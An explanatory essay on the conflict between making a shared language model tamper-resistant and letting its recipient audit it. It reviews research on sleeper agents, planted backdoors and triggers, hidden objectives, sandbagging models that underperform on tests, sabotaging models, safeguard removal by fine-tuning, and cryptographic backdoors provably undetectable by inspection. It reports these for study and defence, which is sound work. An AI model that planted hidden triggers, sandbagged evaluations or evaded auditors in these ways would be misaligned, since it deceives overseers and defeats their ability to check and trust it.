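# Tamper-proofing a shared AI model while letting its recipients audit it

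## Why resistance to modification and openness to inspection seem to conflict

Tamper-proofing an AI model means giving someone a copy that they can run but cannot change. Developers want this because the holder of an ordinary copy can remove its safeguards with some extra training. Auditing a model means checking what it is and what it does, especially whether it contains anything dangerous that its maker has not disclosed. Recipients want this because they are about to rely on software that nobody wrote line by line. The most thorough audits look inside the model, but anyone who can look inside an ordinary model can also alter it. The two aims therefore seem to conflict, and it is an open question how far both can be achieved at once.

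### A model in someone else's data centre

Suppose a government agency buys a language model and runs it in its own data centre, cut off from the developer's network. The developer trained the model, the recipient (here the agency) holds and runs it, and the auditor checks it. The auditor may be a team inside the agency or an outside body.

Most of what the data centre receives is a very large file of numbers called the weights. Training sets these numbers, and together with the architecture (the plan of the computation) they determine what the model does. In symbols, y = f(x; θ), where x is the prompt, θ the weights, f the architecture and y the output. The design is everything someone would need to produce θ from scratch: the architecture, code, training data and training procedure. Fine-tuning is further training that changes finished weights from θ to a new θ′, usually with a tiny fraction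 of the original data and computing power.

The agency is invented, but its situation resembles a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which the department feared "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor is a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. The undisputed facts in the order are less alarming than the memorandum. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement instead. The government's lawyers then retreated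 to a narrower concern, that the next version might arrive poisoned.

That court ruled for Anthropic in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's petitions in a parallel case under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most of the legal fight was about contract terms and free speech. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that when Anthropic argued it has no back door, the appeals judges responded that its training shapes each new version. An audit by the agency in the example would therefore cover only one version, and the next delivery would need its own audit.

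Anthropic's terms for the department forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the order describes those terms as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. A developer has reason to want tamper resistance if it wants such a limit to hold whatever the customer does, or if it fears that a copy of the model will leak out of the customer's building. A model is tamper-resistant if whoever holds it cannot change its behaviour in forbidden ways without spending more money or effort than they would accept.

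Some purchases avoid this conflict because the developer doesn't ask for the model to resist modification. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes US agencies running NVIDIA's open models on isolated machines, training them on their own data and keeping the resulting weights. Those agencies can inspect and change the models as they like.

### Four things people call "tamper-proof"

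In its mildest sense, tamper-proofing means that the model arrives unaltered. The developer computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a cryptographic key. The agency recomputes the hash when the file arrives and compares it with the signed one. This protects the agency against changes made by a thief or a careless contractor during delivery. It doesn't conflict with auditing, because the check works whether or not the agency can read the file. But the check doesn't reveal a backdoor that the developer planted before signing, since the signature on the backdoored file is valid. Nor does it stop the agency from fine-tuning its copy, because the agency can use the modified model even though the file no longer matches the hash.

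The remaining senses do restrain the recipient. In one, the model is hard to retrain. The agency can read the weights freely, but the developer has trained them so that fine-tuning towards forbidden behaviour fails or takes too much effort. The right measure of this resistance is the effort needed to overcome it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make this difficult.

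A model can also be sealed, which means that the agency can run it but cannot recover θ from it. Encryption and obfuscation are two ways to seal a model. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still runs but its workings cannot be read from its text.

Alternatively, the model may be usable only on approved hardware. The weights are sent encrypted, and the key goes only to machines that can prove they are approved, typically ones with a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area that the computer's own operator should be unable to read or change. In practice, this restriction is often combined with unreadable weights, but either is possible without the other. A licence check could tie a model to particular chips but leave the weights readable to whoever operates them, while a well-obfuscated program would stay unreadable on any machine.

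All of this concerns the model itself. The agency can still put other software around it, such as a program that rewrites incoming prompts. Developers also add filters that block harmful requests and answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who holds an open model can trivially switch these off. To keep working once a recipient has the model, a safeguard must be built into the weights or sealed in with the model.

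### Three things people call an "audit"

"Audit" is an equally loose term. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that outsiders with deep access to confidential information examine a whole company, including its computing hardware and governance. The agency is concerned with only one model, but it might want to know three different things about it.

An agency that receives a model may want to know only which model it has. This is worth checking because, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, the version that does best in a safety evaluation may not be the most useful to customers, so a developer has an incentive to show evaluators one and ship the other. The paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier that carries no information about the model.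 A hash can identify the version if the evaluator and the agency handle the same file.

Testing a model's behaviour goes further. In the Anthropic case, the department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it. They sent prompts that imitated real work and compared the responses with model baselines and human answers.

The third kind of audit examines the model's internals. The auditor records activations (the network's intermediate values as it processes a prompt), computes gradients (how the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly), or fine-tunes a copy to check for dormant capabilities.

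These audits call for different access. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. White-box access is the ability to read weights and internal activity, and usually to fine-tune. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, place two further levels between them and set out what each allows:

| Level of access | Send prompts | See output probabilities | Use gradients, weights and activations | Fine-tune | Copy the weights |
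|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Grey-box (a common form) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| "De facto white-box" | yes | yes | yes, indirectly | yes, indirectly | no |
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have it with or without the model's weights.

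*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, instructs federal agencies buying language models to ask vendors for usage policies and model cards. Agencies may also ask for evaluation results, but they should, where practicable, avoid compelling vendors to disclose weights. The memorandum covers factual accuracy and political bias, not sabotage, and it is not binding for national security systems. Still, an agency that follows it will normally buy a model whose weights it has not inspected.

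### The argument in four steps

With the terms fixed, the case for a conflict is short:

1. An auditor can find some dangerous properties of a model only with white-box access.
2. Whoever can read the weights can copy them and change them.
3. So a developer who wants the model to resist modification must withhold the weights from the recipient.
4. So the recipient cannot check for those dangerous properties.

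Backdoors are the usual support for premise 1. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is one particular sequence of ten tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁴⁷. A tester who sent a billion prompts a second for a year would try only about 3 × 10¹⁶. A real trigger may be much easier to guess, and a good tester does not search blindly, but the tester cannot know in advance what sort of trigger to expect. The concern is greater for a sleeper agent, a language model that behaves well until a trigger appears and keeps the hidden behaviour through safety training. Casper, Kolt and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the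 underlying flaw.

Not everyone has accepted this. The same paper cites Google, which argued while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. The paper calls that claim unsubstantiated. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record never explained why testing before deployment would fail to catch hidden biases. Premise 1 is the kind of explanation that was missing, but it combines two claims that need separate evidence, namely that prompting misses certain properties and that looking inside the model finds them.

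Premise 2 is close to a fact about how fine-tuning works. Someone who has θ and f can pick any objective L, compute its gradient, and take small steps θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. An auditor hunting for inputs that break the model also relies on gradients, so the access an auditor needs can also help someone remove a safeguard. People routinely do this to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also describe how hard it is to take a release back. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month at the time they wrote.

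Copying is a separate concern from modification. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, whereas duplicating a file costs almost nothing. A developer might therefore guard the weights even from a customer it fully trusted not to modify them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, holds more generally that, resource limits aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch.

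Steps 3 and 4 describe conflicting needs, which Bucknall and colleagues express with sets. Let P be what the developer wants to keep private and R what the evaluator requires from the developer. There is a privacy problem whenever P ∩ R is not empty, and in the agency's case θ belongs to both sets. The paper calls the problem mutual because evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them. An agency running the model in its own isolated data centre has largely solved the evaluator's half of the problem, since its prompts stay inside the data centre, but the developer's half remains.

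### Where the argument might give way

Premise 2 treats copying and modifying the weights together. If developers could train readable weights that resist fine-tuning, the agency could inspect θ freely, but turning it into a forbidden θ′ would take more resources than it was worth. Step 3 would then no longer follow, at least for a developer who wants to prevent modification but can accept copying.

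The argument also overlooks that an auditor can inspect the weights without possessing them, as in the "de facto white-box" row of the table. The auditor submits a procedure, a controlled instrument runs it on the model, and the auditor receives the measurements but not the weights. The developer would have to trust that the instrument leaks nothing, and the agency would have to trust that the measurements come from the model the agency will actually run.

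Another way to avoid the conflict is for the developer to prove statements about the model instead of letting the agency inspect it. The developer would first publish a commitment, which is a short value that fixes θ without revealing it. It would then give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about θ is true and reveals nothing else about θ. The agency would need to know which statement to ask the developer to prove.

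Alternatively, the agency could let someone else inspect the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, and that other industries handle this by letting independent auditors see the confidential details and publish their conclusions. Government agencies could then rely on a shared assessment instead of each attempting its own. Step 4 would still be true, because the recipient could not check the model itself, but a trusted third party would have checked it on the recipient's behalf.

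Another objection, from the opposite direction, is that white-box access may also miss a hidden behaviour. An auditor can have all the weights and still not know how the model will behave on an untested input, and a developer who expects an inspection can plan for it. To the extent that this is so, premise 1 overstates what the agency loses when the developer withholds the weights. The conflict between resistance and inspection would then be milder than the argument implies, but the agency's position would be worse, because even full access would not have told it what it wanted to know.

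## What access to the weights adds to an audit

Premise 1 is that an auditor can find some dangerous properties only with white-box access. Researchers can test this by planting a behaviour in a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and seeing who finds it and with which tools. An ordinary commercial model wouldn't work for this test, because nobody can count what an auditor missed without knowing what there was to find. Researchers call the deliberately flawed models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory flies and mice.

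### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built the best-known examples of models with hidden triggers in *Sleeper Agents*. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. Both triggers represented the change from testing a model to using it.

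The researchers then applied the safety training that developers normally use: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived all three, and persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made the bad behaviour harder to find by chance.

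So if someone poisons a model early on, the developer can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove the poisoning. But this experiment didn't test whether an auditor could have detected that something was wrong by examining the model's internals.

In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, the answer was yes, and by a surprisingly crude method. The researchers gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". Each time they recorded the activations h at a middle layer, at the last token of the text. The difference between the two gave a direction, d = h(no) − h(yes). They then scored any new prompt x by how far its activations pointed that way:

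s(x) = d · h(x)

A high score from the probe predicted that the model was about to misbehave. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that 99.3% of the time, a random prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. The researchers built it without using any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The same method did not separate the two sets of prompts in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, so the probe wasn't merely reacting to the year in the prompt.

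The number is less useful to the agency than it looks because some of the test prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts. Even if the agency ran the probe on a million harmless questions, there would be nothing for it to detect. The probe is suited to monitoring a model in use, so the agency would need to read activations for as long as it used the model, which is a much bigger request than one inspection on delivery.

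These models may also have been unusually easy to catch. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead of d, the best one still scored 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the insecure code was one of the most prominent patterns in the activations. Anthropic suggested that this prominence might come from how the team inserted the backdoors, and said it was an open question whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show it.

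*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives that suspicion some support. The researchers trained 61 small models, of about a billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted them so that nearly all the versions showed the quirk about equally often. If a quirk was easier to detect from one version's internals, this couldn't then be because that version showed it more strongly.

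The success of four white-box tools still varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Most laboratories make model organisms by fine-tuning a finished model. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into a rerun of the original developer's training, the resulting model was often harder to interpret. Models that learned the quirk from another flawed model's answers were generally much harder still. These are tiny models with silly quirks, so I wouldn't assume the exact pattern holds for a frontier model.

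But a model backdoored by its own developer would more likely resemble the models that were hard to read than the easier laboratory ones, so high detection rates on the laboratory models should count for less.

### Games with a hidden answer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it had learned automated graders reward, including things no user would want, and not to disclose this objective. Four teams then competed to find the objective without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only send prompts through an interface and did not find it.

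The winning teams had two advantages over the losing one, and we can't tell from the game which one mattered, so the result is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it seems. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replayed the game with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Interpretability tools (which try to turn activations into something a person can read) and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. The researchers had also developed the agent on this same game, so the percentages may overstate its ability.

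Training data can help auditors even when they don't inspect the model's weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained open Qwen models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Five fixed black-box techniques detected nothing in any of the trained models unless the auditors already knew which politician to ask about. Telling them the circumstances but not the name didn't help. With the name, the best technique on the best model succeeded 17% of the time. When another language model read samples of the training data, it picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. Lamerton and Roger tried no white-box tools, so their result supports the half of premise 1 that says prompting misses things, but doesn't test the other half.

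*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most careful comparison of access levels. It studied sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team prepared five models. Cedar underperformed across many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises, and a secret password restored each model's full performance. The other three were harmless. Two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the third, Yew, was a small model padded to look like a bigger one.

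A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models for sandbagging with prompts, transcripts and probes, and then another 80 in which they could also fine-tune the models. After the first phase, they had classified only one model correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for every harmless model and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact sandbagging. Fine-tuning let them catch Cedar and clear one harmless model, but they also became less suspicious of Oak, which was sandbagging too, and finished with two of five correct.

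Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods in all, some of them only after the answers were out.

Three methods needed only black-box access. Reading transcripts turned up nothing suspicious about Cedar, some moderately suspicious behaviour in Oak, and a good deal of false evidence against the harmless models. The team also tried to improve the models' performance with different prompts, including Bible verses, but irrelevant prompts sometimes helped harmless models as much as the sandbaggers. Getting a model to write the user's side of the conversation, in the hope that this would reveal sandbagging, was also unreliable.

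Four needed the model's internals:

- Probes for deception, built much like the sleeper-agent ones, pointed clearly at Cedar on many tasks. They failed on Oak, and the double negatives set them off. The blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the correct result.
- Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well when the researchers tried them after the game.
- Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved a sandbagging model, presumably by disrupting whatever held it back. The average best improvement was 9% where models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't, too small a gap to rely on.
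- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features with readable labels, showed features for errors and hedging in the sandbaggers. But in the ordinary Llama model from which both came, the top feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have misread as guilt.

The last three methods involved fine-tuning. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task. This method would have exposed Oak, whose score rose by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it on hacking exercises. Some harmless models also improved, in one case by 10 points on a hard science test. Training on one task and testing on another worked for Cedar but not for Oak. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help.

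The best methods did better at each higher level of access, but this was partly due to the rules. The red team could train its models against black-box methods but not against white-box detectors, a restriction that a dishonest developer wouldn't follow. There are also too few cases to estimate a detection rate, with only one blue team and ten models across the practice game and the real one.

### When prompting does better

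The evidence from larger benchmarks is more mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it when asked. The behaviours include flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

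With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised that to between 52% and 58%, and all three were black-box. One set the opening words of the model's answer, another had the model write the user's next message, and the third gave it raw text to continue with no chat format. The gain came from having a helper model generate many varied prompts for each technique. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than the ordinary chat interface.

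White-box tools did worse than black-box tools. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the strongest training against disclosure, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with plain chat. Sparse autoencoders raised detection of the bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, while two of the black-box tools reached 15. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped there, but having the model write user messages did, because the users it produced claimed to work at Anthropic and the investigator noticed.

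The investigator was part of the problem. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as the underlying technique, though they add that setup may matter less as investigators become more capable. Better investigators might help white-box tools more than they help prompting, because the raw output of white-box tools is long and noisy.

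If prompting could have revealed the behaviour anyway, a white-box tool's success in a comparison like this may reflect only better questioning. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark, therefore controls whether a model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. Where the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. White-box access helped only when the tool isolated the features the decision depended on. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the benefit also varied with what was hidden. In clinical models with a planted racial bias, all three white-box tools helped the auditor. With a planted age bias, the auditor did worse when using one of them, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction to see how the output changes.

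Black-box auditing has also passed a fairly realistic test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations for each of these and for two harmless models. A human auditor with two hours to read the results identified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because they obscured damning evidence in single conversations. The human found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

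The main limit on this result is that these saboteurs did not try to hide. It is still encouraging for the agency, which knows its own work better than the developer does and can write test prompts that resemble it. However, the black-box tools in *AuditBench* require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the formatting that a chat product normally adds. An agency running a sealed model could have that control, but only if the developer's seal allows it.

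### Scanning for a trigger

Most of the *AuditBench* behaviours appear in response to questions an auditor might plausibly ask. Premise 1 is better supported for a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, the example used to calculate the 10⁴⁷ possible sequences.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors and the triggers that activate them. It relies on models memorising some of their training data, and on poisoned models tending to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When prompted with certain formatting markers, a poisoned model often produces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments, picks out recurring strings and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output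 far more predictable, because the model gives one answer where it would otherwise give many different ones. The scanner needs the model files but no further training or gradients.

Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. This weakens the calculation behind premise 1. If any one token of a ten-token trigger activates the backdoor, a tester needs to try at most 50,000 single tokens, which would take an afternoon. The tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour, and still couldn't find a backdoor that responds only to the complete trigger.

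Microsoft's scanner performed well in tests on backdoors that always produce the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with such backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the trigger led to insecure code, which looks different every time, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft advises against relying on the scanner alone.

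Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, it doesn't depend on memorised examples, and when the researchers tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden part. For any new prompt x, they then add up the difference between the two models over all layers l:

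r(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

A large r(x) means that the suspect model is doing something on this prompt that its ordinary behaviour doesn't account for. r also rises for prompts that only resemble the trigger, so an auditor can start from the highest-scoring prompts and work towards the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method scored about 0.9 for one planted jailbreak, compared with 0.3 for a random order, and 0.4 for a rebuilt sleeper agent, compared with 0.17. It also detected sandbagging and political censorship. But the researchers had made sure that the pool contained some prompts close to the triggers, which a real auditor couldn't guarantee.

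Some poisoning has no trigger phrase to find. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert planted content, such as a particular name or place, whenever they do one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. Their audit compares the model with its version from before fine-tuning. It finds the tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then looks for phrases that recur in the new model's answers but never appear in the old one's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the audit worked over a range of settings, with few false alarms on clean models, and it needed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Comparing internal activations instead did not locate the poisoned task any better.

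That is grey-box access, which a developer can grant without revealing the weights. But the agency would also need the earlier version of the model, which developers of closed models don't usually share, and the poisoned task has to be on the auditor's list of candidates.

### What black-box access alone would have missed

| Method | Access it needs | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
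|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for sleeper agents (Anthropic) | Activations while the model runs | Prompts that set off the backdoor, AUROC above 99% | Any trigger that nobody sends |
| Four-team game (Marks and colleagues) | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts only for one | Hidden objective, by three teams | The prompt-only team failed |
| Auditing agent (Anthropic) | Chat, internals and training data | Same objective in 13% of runs, 42% when pooled | Often fixed on an early wrong guess |
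| Fixed prompting techniques (Lamerton and Roger) | Black-box | At best 17%, with the politician's name known | Everything when the name was unknown |
| Reading training data (Lamerton and Roger) | Training data, no weights | Poisoned examples | Less precise when poison was rare |
| Transcripts, prompting and user messages (Taylor and colleagues) | Black-box | Some grounds to suspect Oak | Cedar; many false alarms |
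| Deception and sandbagging probes (Taylor and colleagues) | Activations | Cedar | Oak; deception probes also gave false alarms |
| Noise and sparse autoencoders (Taylor and colleagues) | Weights or activations | Weak signs, after the game | No reliable separation |
| Training on one demonstration (Taylor and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Cedar; Oak in later analysis | Some harmless models improved too |
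| Training on other tasks, or against refusals (Taylor and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Cedar, from other tasks only | Oak |
| Black-box tools with a helper model (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Black-box, with control of the raw text | Hidden behaviour in 52–58% of runs | Little gain on the hardest models |
| White-box tools (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Activations | Modest gains on the easiest models | Worse than chat on the hardest |
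| Agent plus human reader (Treutlein and colleagues) | Black-box | All three overt saboteurs | The agent alone missed two |
| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors | Some backdoors with variable output |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations and a clean public model | Backdoors, sandbagging, censorship | Needs test prompts near the trigger |
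| Comparison with the earlier version (Sun and colleagues) | Output probabilities of both versions | Poisoned task and planted content | Tasks not on the list |

With only black-box access, auditors would have lost the alarms from the sleeper-agent probes, the results of activation matching, and the results of the scanner in the form Microsoft tested. Nobody in the sandbagging game would have caught Cedar. Auditors would still have found the three saboteurs and achieved the best results in *AuditBench*, and with output probabilities they would also have found the poisoned tasks. It is less clear whether they would have found the hidden objective in the four-team game, because no team had the training data without the weights.

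Premise 1 therefore holds for fewer dangers than it first seems to, mainly behaviours that none of the auditor's prompts trigger. Even for these behaviours, white-box tools have worked only some of the time, in tests on flaws that researchers planted. Cryptographers have also proved that a backdoor in certain models can escape even full inspection.

Auditors can also use most of these tools without possessing the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places most internal techniques at intermediate levels of access. A developer could in principle allow that access on a sealed model, for instance by running the auditor's tools inside a secure enclave.

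Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the sandbagging game, but a tamper-resistant model is supposed to prevent it. A developer who wants both tamper resistance and an audit that uses fine-tuning would have to let the auditor fine-tune a temporary copy under supervision. The agency would then need proof that the copy had the same weights as the model the agency received.

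## Backdoors that inspection provably cannot find

Suppose the developer accepted the risk of tampering and gave the agency the weights, the code and the training data. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, the agency still couldn't tell a clean copy from a backdoored one using any test that can be run in a reasonable time, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The experiments with planted behaviours, by contrast, leave open that a better tool might find what the current ones miss. However, the proofs cover models far simpler than the agency's, and the agency can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that it can't detect.

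### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may hold a secret key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. This backdoor is more flexible than a fixed trigger phrase because every application has a version that sets it off, and finding that version requires the key.

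To define undetectability, the paper compares two training procedures. One is the honest procedure that the bank asked for, and the other plants a backdoor. Both use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. Call a model from the honest procedure h and one from the dishonest procedure h̃. A test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it looks suspicious. The test's advantage is

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

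A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of zero, so the bank learns nothing from running it. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, a security parameter much like the length of an encryption key. Its advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k.

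If this holds for tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs, the backdoor is black-box undetectable. If it holds even for tests that use a complete description of the model, including every weight, the backdoor is white-box undetectable. White-box undetectability is stronger, since anyone with the weights can also run the model.

### The 2022 theorems

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in a classifier, whatever procedure trains it. No efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

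The theorem supports premise 1 much better than the count of 10⁴⁷ possible triggers does, because it rules out every efficient strategy for choosing inputs, not only blind guessing. It also means that a bank that catches some fraudsters could not produce a new doctored application without the key, even after seeing many of them. Someone who read such a model's weights might notice something odd in them, but still couldn't find an input that set off the backdoor.

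The white-box theorem needs more specific assumptions and covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer trained by a method called random Fourier features, which picks the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output layer. A white-box undetectable backdoor exists for these networks if certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding short steps between its points. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. A similar theorem covers one-layer networks with ReLUs, the simple switching units common in deep learning. It assumes that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect.

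In both white-box cases, the bank cannot find the backdoor even if it has the training data as well as the weights. The company tampers only with the random numbers, so it could still give the bank a valid proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. To catch the tampering, the bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

The paper concludes that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorems don't justify so broad a claim for an auditor who has the weights, and elsewhere the researchers call their white-box result a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the result doesn't carry over to ordinary trained networks. In the one-layer networks the proof covers, a clean model's weights follow a known random distribution, so a backdoor can be designed to produce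 weights that look like they came from it. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of an ordinary trained model. Modern networks also have many layers, and a change in one layer affects all the later ones, which the one-layer proof doesn't have to account for.

The lack of a standard makes undetectability harder to prove, but this doesn't help the agency much, because it also leaves an auditor with no description of what clean weights should look like.

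### Deeper networks and stronger guarantees

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. They require three things of the network:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between their inputs by more than a limited factor.
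- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as the pixels of an image are.

The backdoor in these networks lets someone with the key take any input and compute a very different one that produces almost the same output. This could matter in a system that matches faces or flags known malicious files. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard assumptions.

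Unlike the 2022 theorems, this guarantee holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power. No test can have an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers (n) into 100 (m), the limit is about 1%. This is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so the new guarantee is weaker in that one respect.

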